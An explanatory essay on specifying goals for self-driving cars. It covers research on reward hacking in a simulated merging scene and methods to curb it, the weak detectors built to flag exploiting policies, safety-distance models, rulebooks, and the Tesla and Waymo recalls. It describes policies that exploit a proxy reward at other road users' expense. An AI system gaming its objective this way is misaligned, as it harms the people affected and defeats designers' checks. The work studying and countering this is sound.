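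*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same merging scene but sampled individual moments from a policy that imitates human drivers. It found a clear positive correlation between average speed and short journeys. Both results can be right, because the correlation depends on whose driving is sampled.

Their definition of reward hacking starts from this dependence. It needs a base policy, which is a way of driving that already works tolerably well. A formula R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two are positively correlated while the base policy drives:

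r = E[ (R̃ − J(base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ · (R − J(base, R)) / σ_R ] > 0

J(base, R) is the base policy's average reward under R, with later rewards discounted, and σ is the standard deviation while it drives. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(base, R)

The first condition rules out formulas that were never reasonable, such as a reward for causing traffic jams. The second sets a threshold, so a policy that is merely mediocre doesn't count as hacking. The correlation barely constrains the proxy in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so average speed can be a good proxy for their driving and still be a very poor one for a car that stops there.

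The threshold is less suitable for judging a car on the road, because it compares total true reward. Suppose an autonomous car has fewer crashes than human drivers and shorter journeys but, like Sisask's simulated car, passes close behind pedestrians. Its total could still be higher than the base policy's. Its behaviour would then not be reward hacking under this definition, even though its designers never wanted it to pass so close and pedestrians could reasonably object.

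### Staying close to a trusted policy

If the proxy is reliable only for familiar driving, one remedy is to penalise the car for leaving familiar driving. This is called regularisation. Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise:

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ², with χ² = Σ μ_π² / μ_base − 1

Here μ is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, again with later moments discounted. The sum runs over all combinations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

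For example, suppose the car can only be standing on the slip road or moving, and the base policy stands there 1 per cent of the time. A new policy that stands there 10 per cent of the time has a χ² of 0.82, and one that stands there 50 per cent of the time has a χ² of 24. If the base policy never stood there, χ² would be infinite for any policy that did.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in true reward:

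ΔJ(R) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔJ(R̃) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

ΔJ is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's. If r is 0.8 and the car stands still 10 per cent of the time, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward has risen by more than 0.54 standard deviations. If the car stands still 50 per cent of the time, the proxy reward must rise by almost 3 standard deviations.

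They tested the method in the merging scene. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy (imitates human drivers) | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no regularisation | −57.38 |
| Average speed, best penalty on actions alone | −1.29 |
| Average speed, best penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
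| True reward | −0.93 |

Without regularisation, the result was 25 times as bad as the base policy. The best penalty recovered 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought.

The result depends heavily on λ. At half the best value, the median was still good (−1.35), but the standard deviation across the five runs was 30, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of the best value, the median fell to −54. Laidlaw and colleagues identified the best λ by comparing true rewards, which a company can't do without knowing the true reward.

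A penalty on actions alone is easier to compute, because it compares only what the new policy and the base policy would do in the same situation. Cornelisse and colleagues used this kind of penalty to tie self-play to a clone of human driving. But small differences in action can lead to very different situations. Suppose that in each time step a human driver has a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping on the slip road, the new policy has a 1 per cent chance, and neither moves again after stopping. After 100 steps, the probability of having stopped is about 10 per cent for the human and 63 per cent for the new policy. The simpler penalty did nearly as well as the fuller one in traffic, but it failed to improve on the base policy in the insulin simulation.

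The fuller penalty requires a second network, which learns to tell the two policies' driving apart, and new simulated drives from both policies in every round of training. It also discourages every departure from the base policy. If the base policy copies human drivers, the penalty applies when the car keeps to a speed limit that most of them ignore, and it may apply when the car makes an emergency manoeuvre that is rare in the recordings.

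### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation but don't trust the proxy itself. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and train the car to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

max over π of min over R of J(π, R)

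The solution again combines the proxy reward with a penalty for departing from the trusted policy. The proxy gets a weight of r and the penalty a weight of √(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 these are 0.9 and 0.44, and at r = 0.3 they are 0.3 and 0.95. A designer who trusts the proxy less uses a lower r, which keeps the car closer to familiar driving.

In the traffic test, the proxy combined speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles, while the true reward used journey time instead of speed. The new method had a better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and a competitive true reward. The researchers also sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels. The new method had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of these levels.

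A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out far-fetched rewards that would make the car too cautious, and designers can see from the worst-case weights which features a policy doesn't adequately account for. Its advantage shrank when the true reward contained a feature that was missing during training, which is likely for a real car.

In a situation that the trusted policy never reaches, the correlation imposes no limit on the reward, so the worst possible reward is infinitely bad. Liu and colleagues excluded drives that reached such situations from the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. Training the second network for longer made these situations much rarer, which suggests that the earlier method's weakness came partly from a poor estimate of what counts as unfamiliar. Designers must also choose r without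 knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues picked 0.3 for traffic because it gave the best worst-case result, and they acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing it.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design also prepares the car for several possible rewards, but it infers which are plausible from the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) defines the problem as inferring the true reward from the written one and the setting the designer wrote it for. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the key assumption that designers tend to choose a reward formula that produces good behaviour in the training environment.

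The procedure has four steps:

1. List the possible true rewards and give each a starting probability.
2. For each one, work out how well a car trained on the written formula would have driven in the training environment.
3. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the true rewards under which it would have driven well.
4. In a new situation, choose a plan that is acceptable under all the rewards that remain plausible.

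Suppose a designer writes a reward while testing on dry roads, and it has no term for standing water. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that driving through water is harmful. The reward works equally well on dry roads whether or not water is harmful, so her choice of reward gives no evidence about this and the probability stays at 5 per cent. The car then reaches a flooded street, where a detour would take 60 seconds.

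| Plan | Reward if water is harmless (95%) | Reward if water is harmful (5%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0 | −1,000 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Take the detour | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |

The planner that follows the written reward and the one that maximises the average both drive through. Only the planner that considers the worst case takes the detour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that planning with the average disregards uncertainty about the reward. The paper proposes letting designers write a separate formula for each training environment, then combining the formulas as independent evidence, so that designers don't have to find one formula that works everywhere.

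If the test roads had included floods, the missing term for water would have been evidence that water is harmless. Suppose the designer would have had a 1 per cent chance of settling for this formula if water were harmful, and a 50 per cent chance if it were harmless. The probability that water is harmful would then fall from 5 to 0.1 per cent.

The assumption fits the trial-and-error tuning found in the audit of published rewards, but it fails when reward hacking happens in the training environment, as in the merging scene. Inverse reward design would then treat the designer's choice of average speed as evidence that she doesn't mind a car being stuck on the slip road.

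Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method can't account for a hazard that is missing from its list of features. Calculating the probabilities also takes a lot of computation, because it involves working out what behaviour each formula would lead to. Pan and colleagues cite the method for the hacking experiment, which took place in a grid of 10 by 10 squares, a much simpler setting than a city street.

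Cautious planning has its own difficulties in traffic. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of the whole trajectory, and comparing rewards with a baseline. The choice of baseline matters on a road because, if the baseline is a stationary car, stopping counts as safe by definition, even in a fast lane with a lorry behind.

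### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, let the car exploit a proxy reward in simulation and then correct that reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to the proxy. It trains a policy on the current reward, then asks people to compare the policy's drives with those of a reference policy. A network learns the correction from their answers, and the cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

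The comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model. If the average speeds in the merging example are treated as total scores, the drive in which the car stays on the slip road scores 28.6 and the one in which it merges scores 27.0. The uncorrected reward gives a 17 per cent chance that someone prefers merging. If people do prefer it, training could raise the score for merging or lower the score for staying. A correction of −4 to the score for staying raises the predicted chance to 92 per cent.

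The training loss favours lowering the score of the worse drive:

loss = L_pref + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

L_pref is the usual loss for predicting preferences. L⁺ penalises any correction to a pair of drives that the proxy reward already ranks correctly. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, L⁻ penalises corrections to the drive that people preferred. L⁺ and L⁻ together steer the network towards correcting only what the proxy scored too highly. Designers often write rewards that err in this way, but not always, so the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over successive rounds to allow other corrections.

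In the merging scene, the repair method matched the best alternative, which learns a reward entirely from comparisons, after two rounds of correction. It was more stable than the other methods, and none of them beat it after the first round. However, traffic was the only one of the four environments in which it never led all of them by a statistically significant margin. Each average comes from three training runs. When the researchers trained cars for longer on the repaired traffic reward, the driving stayed as good or improved. In the insulin simulation, longer training eventually made the results worse, so the repaired reward still had exploitable flaws.

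The researchers simulated the comparisons instead of asking people, because expert judgements would have cost too much. They generated the answers from the true reward, with some random error. This makes the test easier than a real one, because the simulated answers are always based on the true reward of the whole drive, while a person might not notice that one car out of 21 has been left behind. The method can't correct harm that raters don't see. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the car will end up at least as good as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing, but the proof assumes error-free answers.

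### From simulated merging to real roads

All the traffic results above come from one family of simulations, and nearly all involve the merging scene. They confirm that an optimiser reliably finds this exploit and that several methods can suppress it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a different reward would go wrong in a different scene.

The traffic is also very simple. The trained policy mostly controls acceleration, the human drivers follow a formula, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The reward covers the whole traffic stream, whereas a robotaxi has its own passenger to deliver and would lose its progress reward if it parked on a slip road, so this exact exploit is unlikely in service. But the mechanism could carry over, with many small gains on the proxy outweighing one large loss that the proxy barely measures.

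Even the "true" reward is a proxy for what people want from a car. It measures journey times and acceleration, and has no separate term for injuries. Recovering 84 per cent of the possible improvement in this reward does not show how well a method meets those wants.

Public evidence from commercial training is scarce. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour across machine learning. They write that researchers mostly share such stories informally and seldom document them. The shortage of published cases from driverless-car companies is therefore weak evidence that their planners don't exploit their rewards. Collections of anecdotes also can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody records the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a faulty order of priorities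 can reach public roads, but the filing doesn't describe a planner that learned to exploit a reward.

Engineers can correct a wrong reward by testing the car and changing the reward when the car does something absurd. Some failures, such as blocking a slip road, are easy to spot in a replay. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that this process can eventually produce usable rewards, but they suspect that it is slow and depends on expertise that many designers lack.

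The argument is convincing for gross exploits if someone watches the drives or measures something other than the proxy. An engineer who only checked average speed in the merging scene would see an improvement. The argument is weaker for rare exploits. If a planner does something dangerous once every 100,000 km, a 50,000 km test has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. A fleet that drives a million kilometres a week would do it about ten times a week.

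Small exploits of a wrong objective are even harder to detect, because no single drive looks wrong. If a planner passes cyclists 10 centimetres closer than it used to, an engineer would need statistics from thousands of passes to notice.

Automatic checks could help, but Pan and colleagues' early attempts were unreliable. They built three detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one and flag large differences. When average speed replaced journey time in the objective, the detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The two that did worst on that test scored highest in a scene where a motorway narrows, at 89 per cent, so an engineer would have to know what kind of exploit to expect before choosing a detector.

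## Traffic rules, safety distances and the order of priorities

If engineers can't count on detecting a bad trade after training, they can forbid it beforehand. In a weighted cost function every term has a price, so enough saved time can always pay for a little more danger. A hard constraint takes one quantity out of that exchange by giving it a limit:

minimise J(τ) subject to g(τ) ≤ L

Here τ is a trajectory, J its cost, g the quantity to control, such as collision probability, and L the limit. In the earlier crosswalk example, the collision probability was 0.001 if the car kept its speed, 0.0001 if it slowed down and 0.00001 if it stopped. With a limit of 0.0001, the car can't keep its speed, however late the passenger is. It slows down because that has a lower J than stopping. With a limit of 0.00005 it has to stop, and with a limit of 0.000001 none of the three options is permitted.

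Designers who set a limit are therefore still choosing how much risk to accept, but the car cannot break that limit to gain comfort or progress. They also have to decide what the car should do when no available motion satisfies the limit.

### A safe following distance

Planners can't estimate such small probabilities reliably. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) replaces them with assumptions about the worst that other people will reasonably do. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS is an interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

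A driver who prepared for everything that others could physically do would never leave the parking space. On a busy motorway, the surrounding cars could box her in and hit her, and nothing she did would prevent it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash, which is a weaker promise than a car that is never in one. It turns five rules into formulas:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
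- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the car in front, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

A rear car travelling at v_r follows a front car travelling at v_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The safe gap is the rear car's longest possible stopping distance minus the front car's shortest, or zero if the difference is negative.

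Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 7.9 metres and speeds up to 16.5 m/s. It needs another 34.0 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 14.1 metres. The safe gap is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 metres, which is just under two seconds of driving at 15 m/s.

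When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped too close to the car in front, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a car starts at a safe distance and always responds this way, it never hits the car in front. It either regains a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

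When several cars are nearby, the planner can calculate a limit for each one separately and obey the strictest. This is much faster than solving a game between all of them, as long as they share the same road layout.

### The assumed values set the safety level

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max. Only that value changes in the table. The last column assumes that all cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the safe gap.

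| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap at 15 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 19.4 m | 2,210 |
| 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1,640 |
| 10 m/s² | 30.7 m | 1,510 |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 41.9 m | 1,150 |

If the designers assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but it brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car that follows the formula exactly can still hit it at about 17 km/h without its planner breaking any rule. This is unlikely, because the rear car must also have accelerated during its response time and then braked no harder than 4 m/s².

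Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that larger values make the model more reliable and the driving more defensive, and they want regulators to set the values. Their argument is sound, although Mobileye had a commercial interest in regulators adopting its model. Each value trades traffic flow against safety for everyone on the road, and a company acting alone has a reason to choose values that get its passengers to their destinations sooner.

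Few regulators had done so when IEEE (2022), the engineering association, looked for precedents and found two. German rules allow a car to assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN clause is a weaker precedent than IEEE suggests, because it concerns how hard the automated car itself brakes.

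### What a car may assume about pedestrians

Pedestrians can start, stop and turn almost instantly, so assumptions about them matter even more. IEEE standard 2846, published in 2022, covers what developers of safety models must assume about other road users. IEEE asks them to consider reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

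The standard goes through common situations and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. For a pedestrian beside the road, these include sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. For a pedestrian who is crossing, including one crossing against a red signal, they include walking speed and how quickly the person can turn. The standard also covers junctions where a bus or a hill hides someone.

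Developers have to find the values themselves. IEEE (2024) offers guidance in a companion document, IEEE 3321. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took values from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. They used the highest value anyone reached in each situation. Among 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside the road, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s.

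IEEE's review of earlier studies lists much higher speeds for people crossing the road. Average speeds at crosswalks include 1.5 and 1.93 m/s, and in one study the fastest person crossing illegally at a junction reached 4.6 m/s. Another entry gives 12.4 m/s for a runner, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record.

An example shows how much depends on this choice. A woman stands 2 metres from the car's path. The car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². At every moment, it must be able either to stop before it reaches her or to get past before she can step in front of it. If she could reach its path in T seconds, its highest safe speed (ignoring the length of the car) is:

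v = 2 × 5 × (T − 0.5)

| Assumed top speed towards the road | T | Highest safe speed past her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 m/s | 9.1 s | Above any speed limit |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 30 km/h |
| 1.93 m/s | 1.04 s | 19 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s | 0.43 s | The car can't pass |

All four speeds come from measurements of real people. The lowest is nearly useless as a limit for someone who might step out, because Certad and colleagues' "beside the road" cases include only people whose path never meets the car's. Anyone who steps out falls under a separate crossing situation. To choose a value, the developer would again have to predict whether the woman will step out. IEEE places perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

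Three hours of video is also too little to measure how often rare behaviour occurs. If one person in 100,000 runs into the road without looking, there is a 93 per cent chance that none of the 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users in the Aachen data would do so. A university campus has few young children, too.

### Rulebooks

A car has to follow many rules besides keeping its distance, and they often conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, ranked its rules to handle these conflicts.

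Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. If a speed rule scores 0 below the limit and 1 above it, a car that has to speed for a good reason gets no further penalty for going even faster. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

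A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x counts as at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves down only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. Comfort ranks near the bottom, so no gain in comfort can justify breaking a rule above it.

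### A cyclist and a solid line

Suppose a stopped cyclist takes up the outer metre of a lane that is 3.2 metres wide and has a solid centre line. An autonomous car 1.9 metres wide comes up behind her, and its designers want it to leave 1.5 metres of room when it passes. If it stays in its lane, it can leave her at most 30 centimetres. To leave 1.5 metres, it has to cross the line by 1.2 metres.

For comparison, the last column gives the total weighted cost, with a weight of 10 on being blocked and 1 on each of the others.

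| Option | Blocked | Room missing (m) | Distance over the line (m) | Discomfort | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind her | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pass within the lane | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | **1.2** |
| Cross the line partly | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Cross the line fully | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The weighted planner passes her with 30 centimetres to spare. The penalty for leaving too little room equals the penalty for crossing the line, so a difference of half a unit in the discomfort penalty decides how close the car comes to her.

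One possible ranking puts avoiding collisions first, followed by not being blocked, leaving room for the cyclist, not crossing the solid line, and comfort. No option involves a collision. The planner rejects waiting because the car would be blocked. Of the other three options, only fully crossing the line leaves the cyclist enough room, so the planner chooses it without comparing comfort. If the designers rank the line above the cyclist's room, the planner passes 30 centimetres from her instead. Censi and colleagues found the same effect with a stationary vehicle in place of the cyclist. Their planner crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and stayed in its lane when the order was reversed.

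The ranking also needs a sensible measure for each rule. Suppose another car is coming the other way. Crossing the line would now cause a collision, so the planner rules it out. Waiting behind the cyclist still counts as being blocked, and avoiding that ranks above leaving her enough room, so the car squeezes past her when a decent driver would wait five seconds. The order of the rules is defensible, but the measure treats a short wait like a permanent obstruction. The designers could fix this, for example by counting only waits of more than a minute.

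If she is riding at 15 km/h, the opposite problem appears. The car can follow her, so it isn't blocked, and a strict ranking keeps it behind her until the solid line ends, however long the delay. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, if the road is clear. A rule that only measures the distance over the line would omit this exception. Even with the exception, the car could lose its permission halfway through the manoeuvre if she sped up slightly.

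### Where constraints and rankings fail

Hard limits can contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example where two roads with different shapes meet, and a car must follow one road's course to respond properly to one vehicle and the other road's course to respond properly to another. They add rules about which road has priority to deal with such cases. Without these rules, a car on a main road might brake for every vehicle approaching a stop sign on a side street, because the approaching vehicle's sideways speed makes it look like a threat.

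A set of limits may also have no solution. In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s that can brake at only 3.5 m/s². The car needs almost 13 metres to stop, and the vehicles are moving towards it. A planner with an absolute ban on collisions has no permitted plan in this case. A planner with a rulebook can still choose, because it can always compare two bad outcomes and take the less bad one.

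The same test shows how an order of priorities can favour the company that writes it. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down and would hit the oncoming vehicle less hard. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault took priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed. Legal fault is a proxy for wrongdoing, and prioritising it here made the collision more violent. Drivers who stay in their lane are easier to anticipate, which is an argument for this ranking, but the people in both vehicles might prefer the slower crash.

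Traffic law is too vague to copy directly into software. "Reasonable care" has no unit of measurement, and its meaning shifts as courts decide cases. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their cars, but estimated that fully covering the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would group these into about a dozen priority ranks, with human safety at the top, and they consider the rest of the order open to debate. They argue that nations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after public discussion, rather than leave them to engineers.

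Developers can also learn parts of a rulebook from data. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance around obstacles this way, so that the car fits in with local driving, and ranking safety rules above the clearance rule. This ranking protects people from collisions, but the car could still learn to pass cyclists as closely as local drivers do.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Local driving customs can also be illegal. Many American drivers roll slowly through stop signs when nobody is coming. In October 2020, Tesla began offering this as an option in Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision.

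According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report, its rolling-stop feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. The feature worked only if the driver had switched it on, visibility was good enough, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature. After meetings with NHTSA, it recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled rolling stops with a software update.

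Under Tesla's conditions, a single rolling stop is arguably not very dangerous. At 9 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 2 metres. But conditions that depend on detection do not protect a road user whom the car fails to detect. An unconditional stop gives the sensors more time and protects people whom the software has missed. If a designer ranks progress above the stop sign whenever the road looks empty, every car with that software loses this protection.

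Regulators don't object to every informal driving habit, and Waymo's more assertive cars cross a double yellow line to get past a stopped delivery truck. Developers therefore can't rely on what human drivers do to predict what regulators will accept.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When designers rank rules strictly, a small error in measuring compliance with a high-ranked rule can override every rule below it. Waymo's school-bus recall is the best-documented case of this on public roads, although the company has not said whether its software uses a rulebook.

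In the Atlanta incident of 22 September 2025, the car came out of a side street on the right of the school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then turned right to clear the corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side.

The recall report published by NHTSA traces this behaviour to the new prediction method in the August 2025 release, which was widely deployed in mid-September. A waiting car sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus was still signalling.

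The waiting car could have been subject to two rules, one to wait for a signalling bus and one not to impede priority vehicles. While the software classified the car as impeding nobody, the second rule had no effect, so its rank didn't matter. Once the new predictions led the software to classify the car as in the way, even mistakenly, the ranking determined what the car did. Tests of the old release could have revealed this only if they covered situations in which both rules applied.

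Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why its cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses, so outsiders can't measure the effect of the new priority alone.

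On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall after also looking at how often human drivers pass buses illegally. The 12 citations linked to the fault date from 25 September to 14 November, and none involved a collision.

### Incidents that the recall does not explain

School districts counted more incidents than the 12 citations in Waymo's report. The Austin district had documented 19 by late November, according to an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Atlanta's schools had reported six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and video showed a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times. The faulty release may have caused some of these 25 incidents without leading to a citation. But Atlanta's count begins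 in May, three months before that release, so at least the earliest case probably had a different cause.

The Austin district wrote that five violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place, as School Bus Fleet reported. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. The old software can't explain later incidents, though. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 19 December, a month after the update was complete, a Waymo car in Austin drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By late January the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta.

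In the incident of 12 January 2026, the Waymo behaved better than the human drivers around it until a remote assistant 1,800 kilometres away gave it a wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four human drivers passed the bus before the assistant replied. The car then moved off, and another driver followed it past the bus.

The remedy would be to limit what a remote assistant can authorise. For example, Waymo could keep the car stationary whenever its cameras detect flashing red lights, whatever the assistant answers. In December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the car or an assistant uses when deciding to pass a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

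The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students get on and off buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. A pause would have prevented the incidents whatever their cause, but it would have kept Waymo's cars off the road during some of the busiest hours of the day.

NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reported. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. It is meant to assess the remedy and find out what caused the later incidents, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix, but it is too early to conclude that the fix failed, because the new priority may work as intended while remote assistance, perception or some other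 part of the software causes the later incidents.

Waymo said in The Straits Times that it has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but citations are an imperfect measure because they depend on cameras and police action, and the period includes the summer holidays.

Waymo has also said that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. That is a low standard, since Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. Testing the claim would require comparing the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for Waymo's cars and for human drivers in the same cities. NHTSA has requested the number of encounters for each vehicle, but neither the regulator nor Waymo has published the violation rate.

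### Careful and competent driving

The school-bus cases reached regulators only after the cars were on the road, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA doesn't approve new technology in advance. Britain and the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations check automated cars before allowing them on the road, so they need a driving standard to check them against.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

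"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving. A careful and competent driver doesn't drive past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing, even if millions of other people do. So a company would not meet the standard just by showing that its cars break this rule less often than the public does. The phrase still leaves much open to interpretation, including how often a competent driver may make a mistake.

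UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, is more specific. The system must obey local traffic rules and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations the regulation gives numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than:

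t = v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v_rel is the difference in speed in m/s. The formula assumes that the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If it is closing on the other vehicle at 10 m/s, it must cope with any cut-in that leaves it more than 1.18 seconds before a collision. The regulation also requires it to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), which is an ordinary walking pace and slower than a run.

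These numbers work like the assumed values in RSS, except that governments have agreed on them in public. They cover only a few situations, on roads where cyclists and pedestrians are rare. Neither the British Act nor the UN regulation specifies whether leaving a cyclist enough room takes priority over not crossing a solid line, so developers have to choose the order and persuade the authorities to accept it.

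## Emergency braking and stopping after a fault or crash

The cut-in formula in UN Regulation 157 assumes that the car starts braking after 0.35 seconds. Before braking, the planner has to determine whether the danger is real, because sensors and forecasts produce false alarms. The car may hit someone if the planner waits for certainty, but braking hard at every hint of danger may cause the driver behind to hit the car.

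### How sure the planner needs to be

Let p be the probability of a collision if the car doesn't brake, C_miss the cost of missing a real hazard and C_false the cost of an emergency stop for nothing. Not braking costs p · C_miss on average, and braking costs (1 − p) · C_false. The car should therefore brake when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) designs collision alarms by comparing harms in this way. In its example, an unnoticed collision is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is a collision probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If a missed hazard is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent. The car should make an emergency stop even at exactly that risk, although 9,999 out of 10,000 such stops are unnecessary.

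The right threshold also depends on who is behind. If a motorcyclist is following closely, and the chance of injuring him makes an unnecessary stop 100 times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. A planner with one fixed threshold will either brake too often when he is behind it or too rarely when the road behind is empty.

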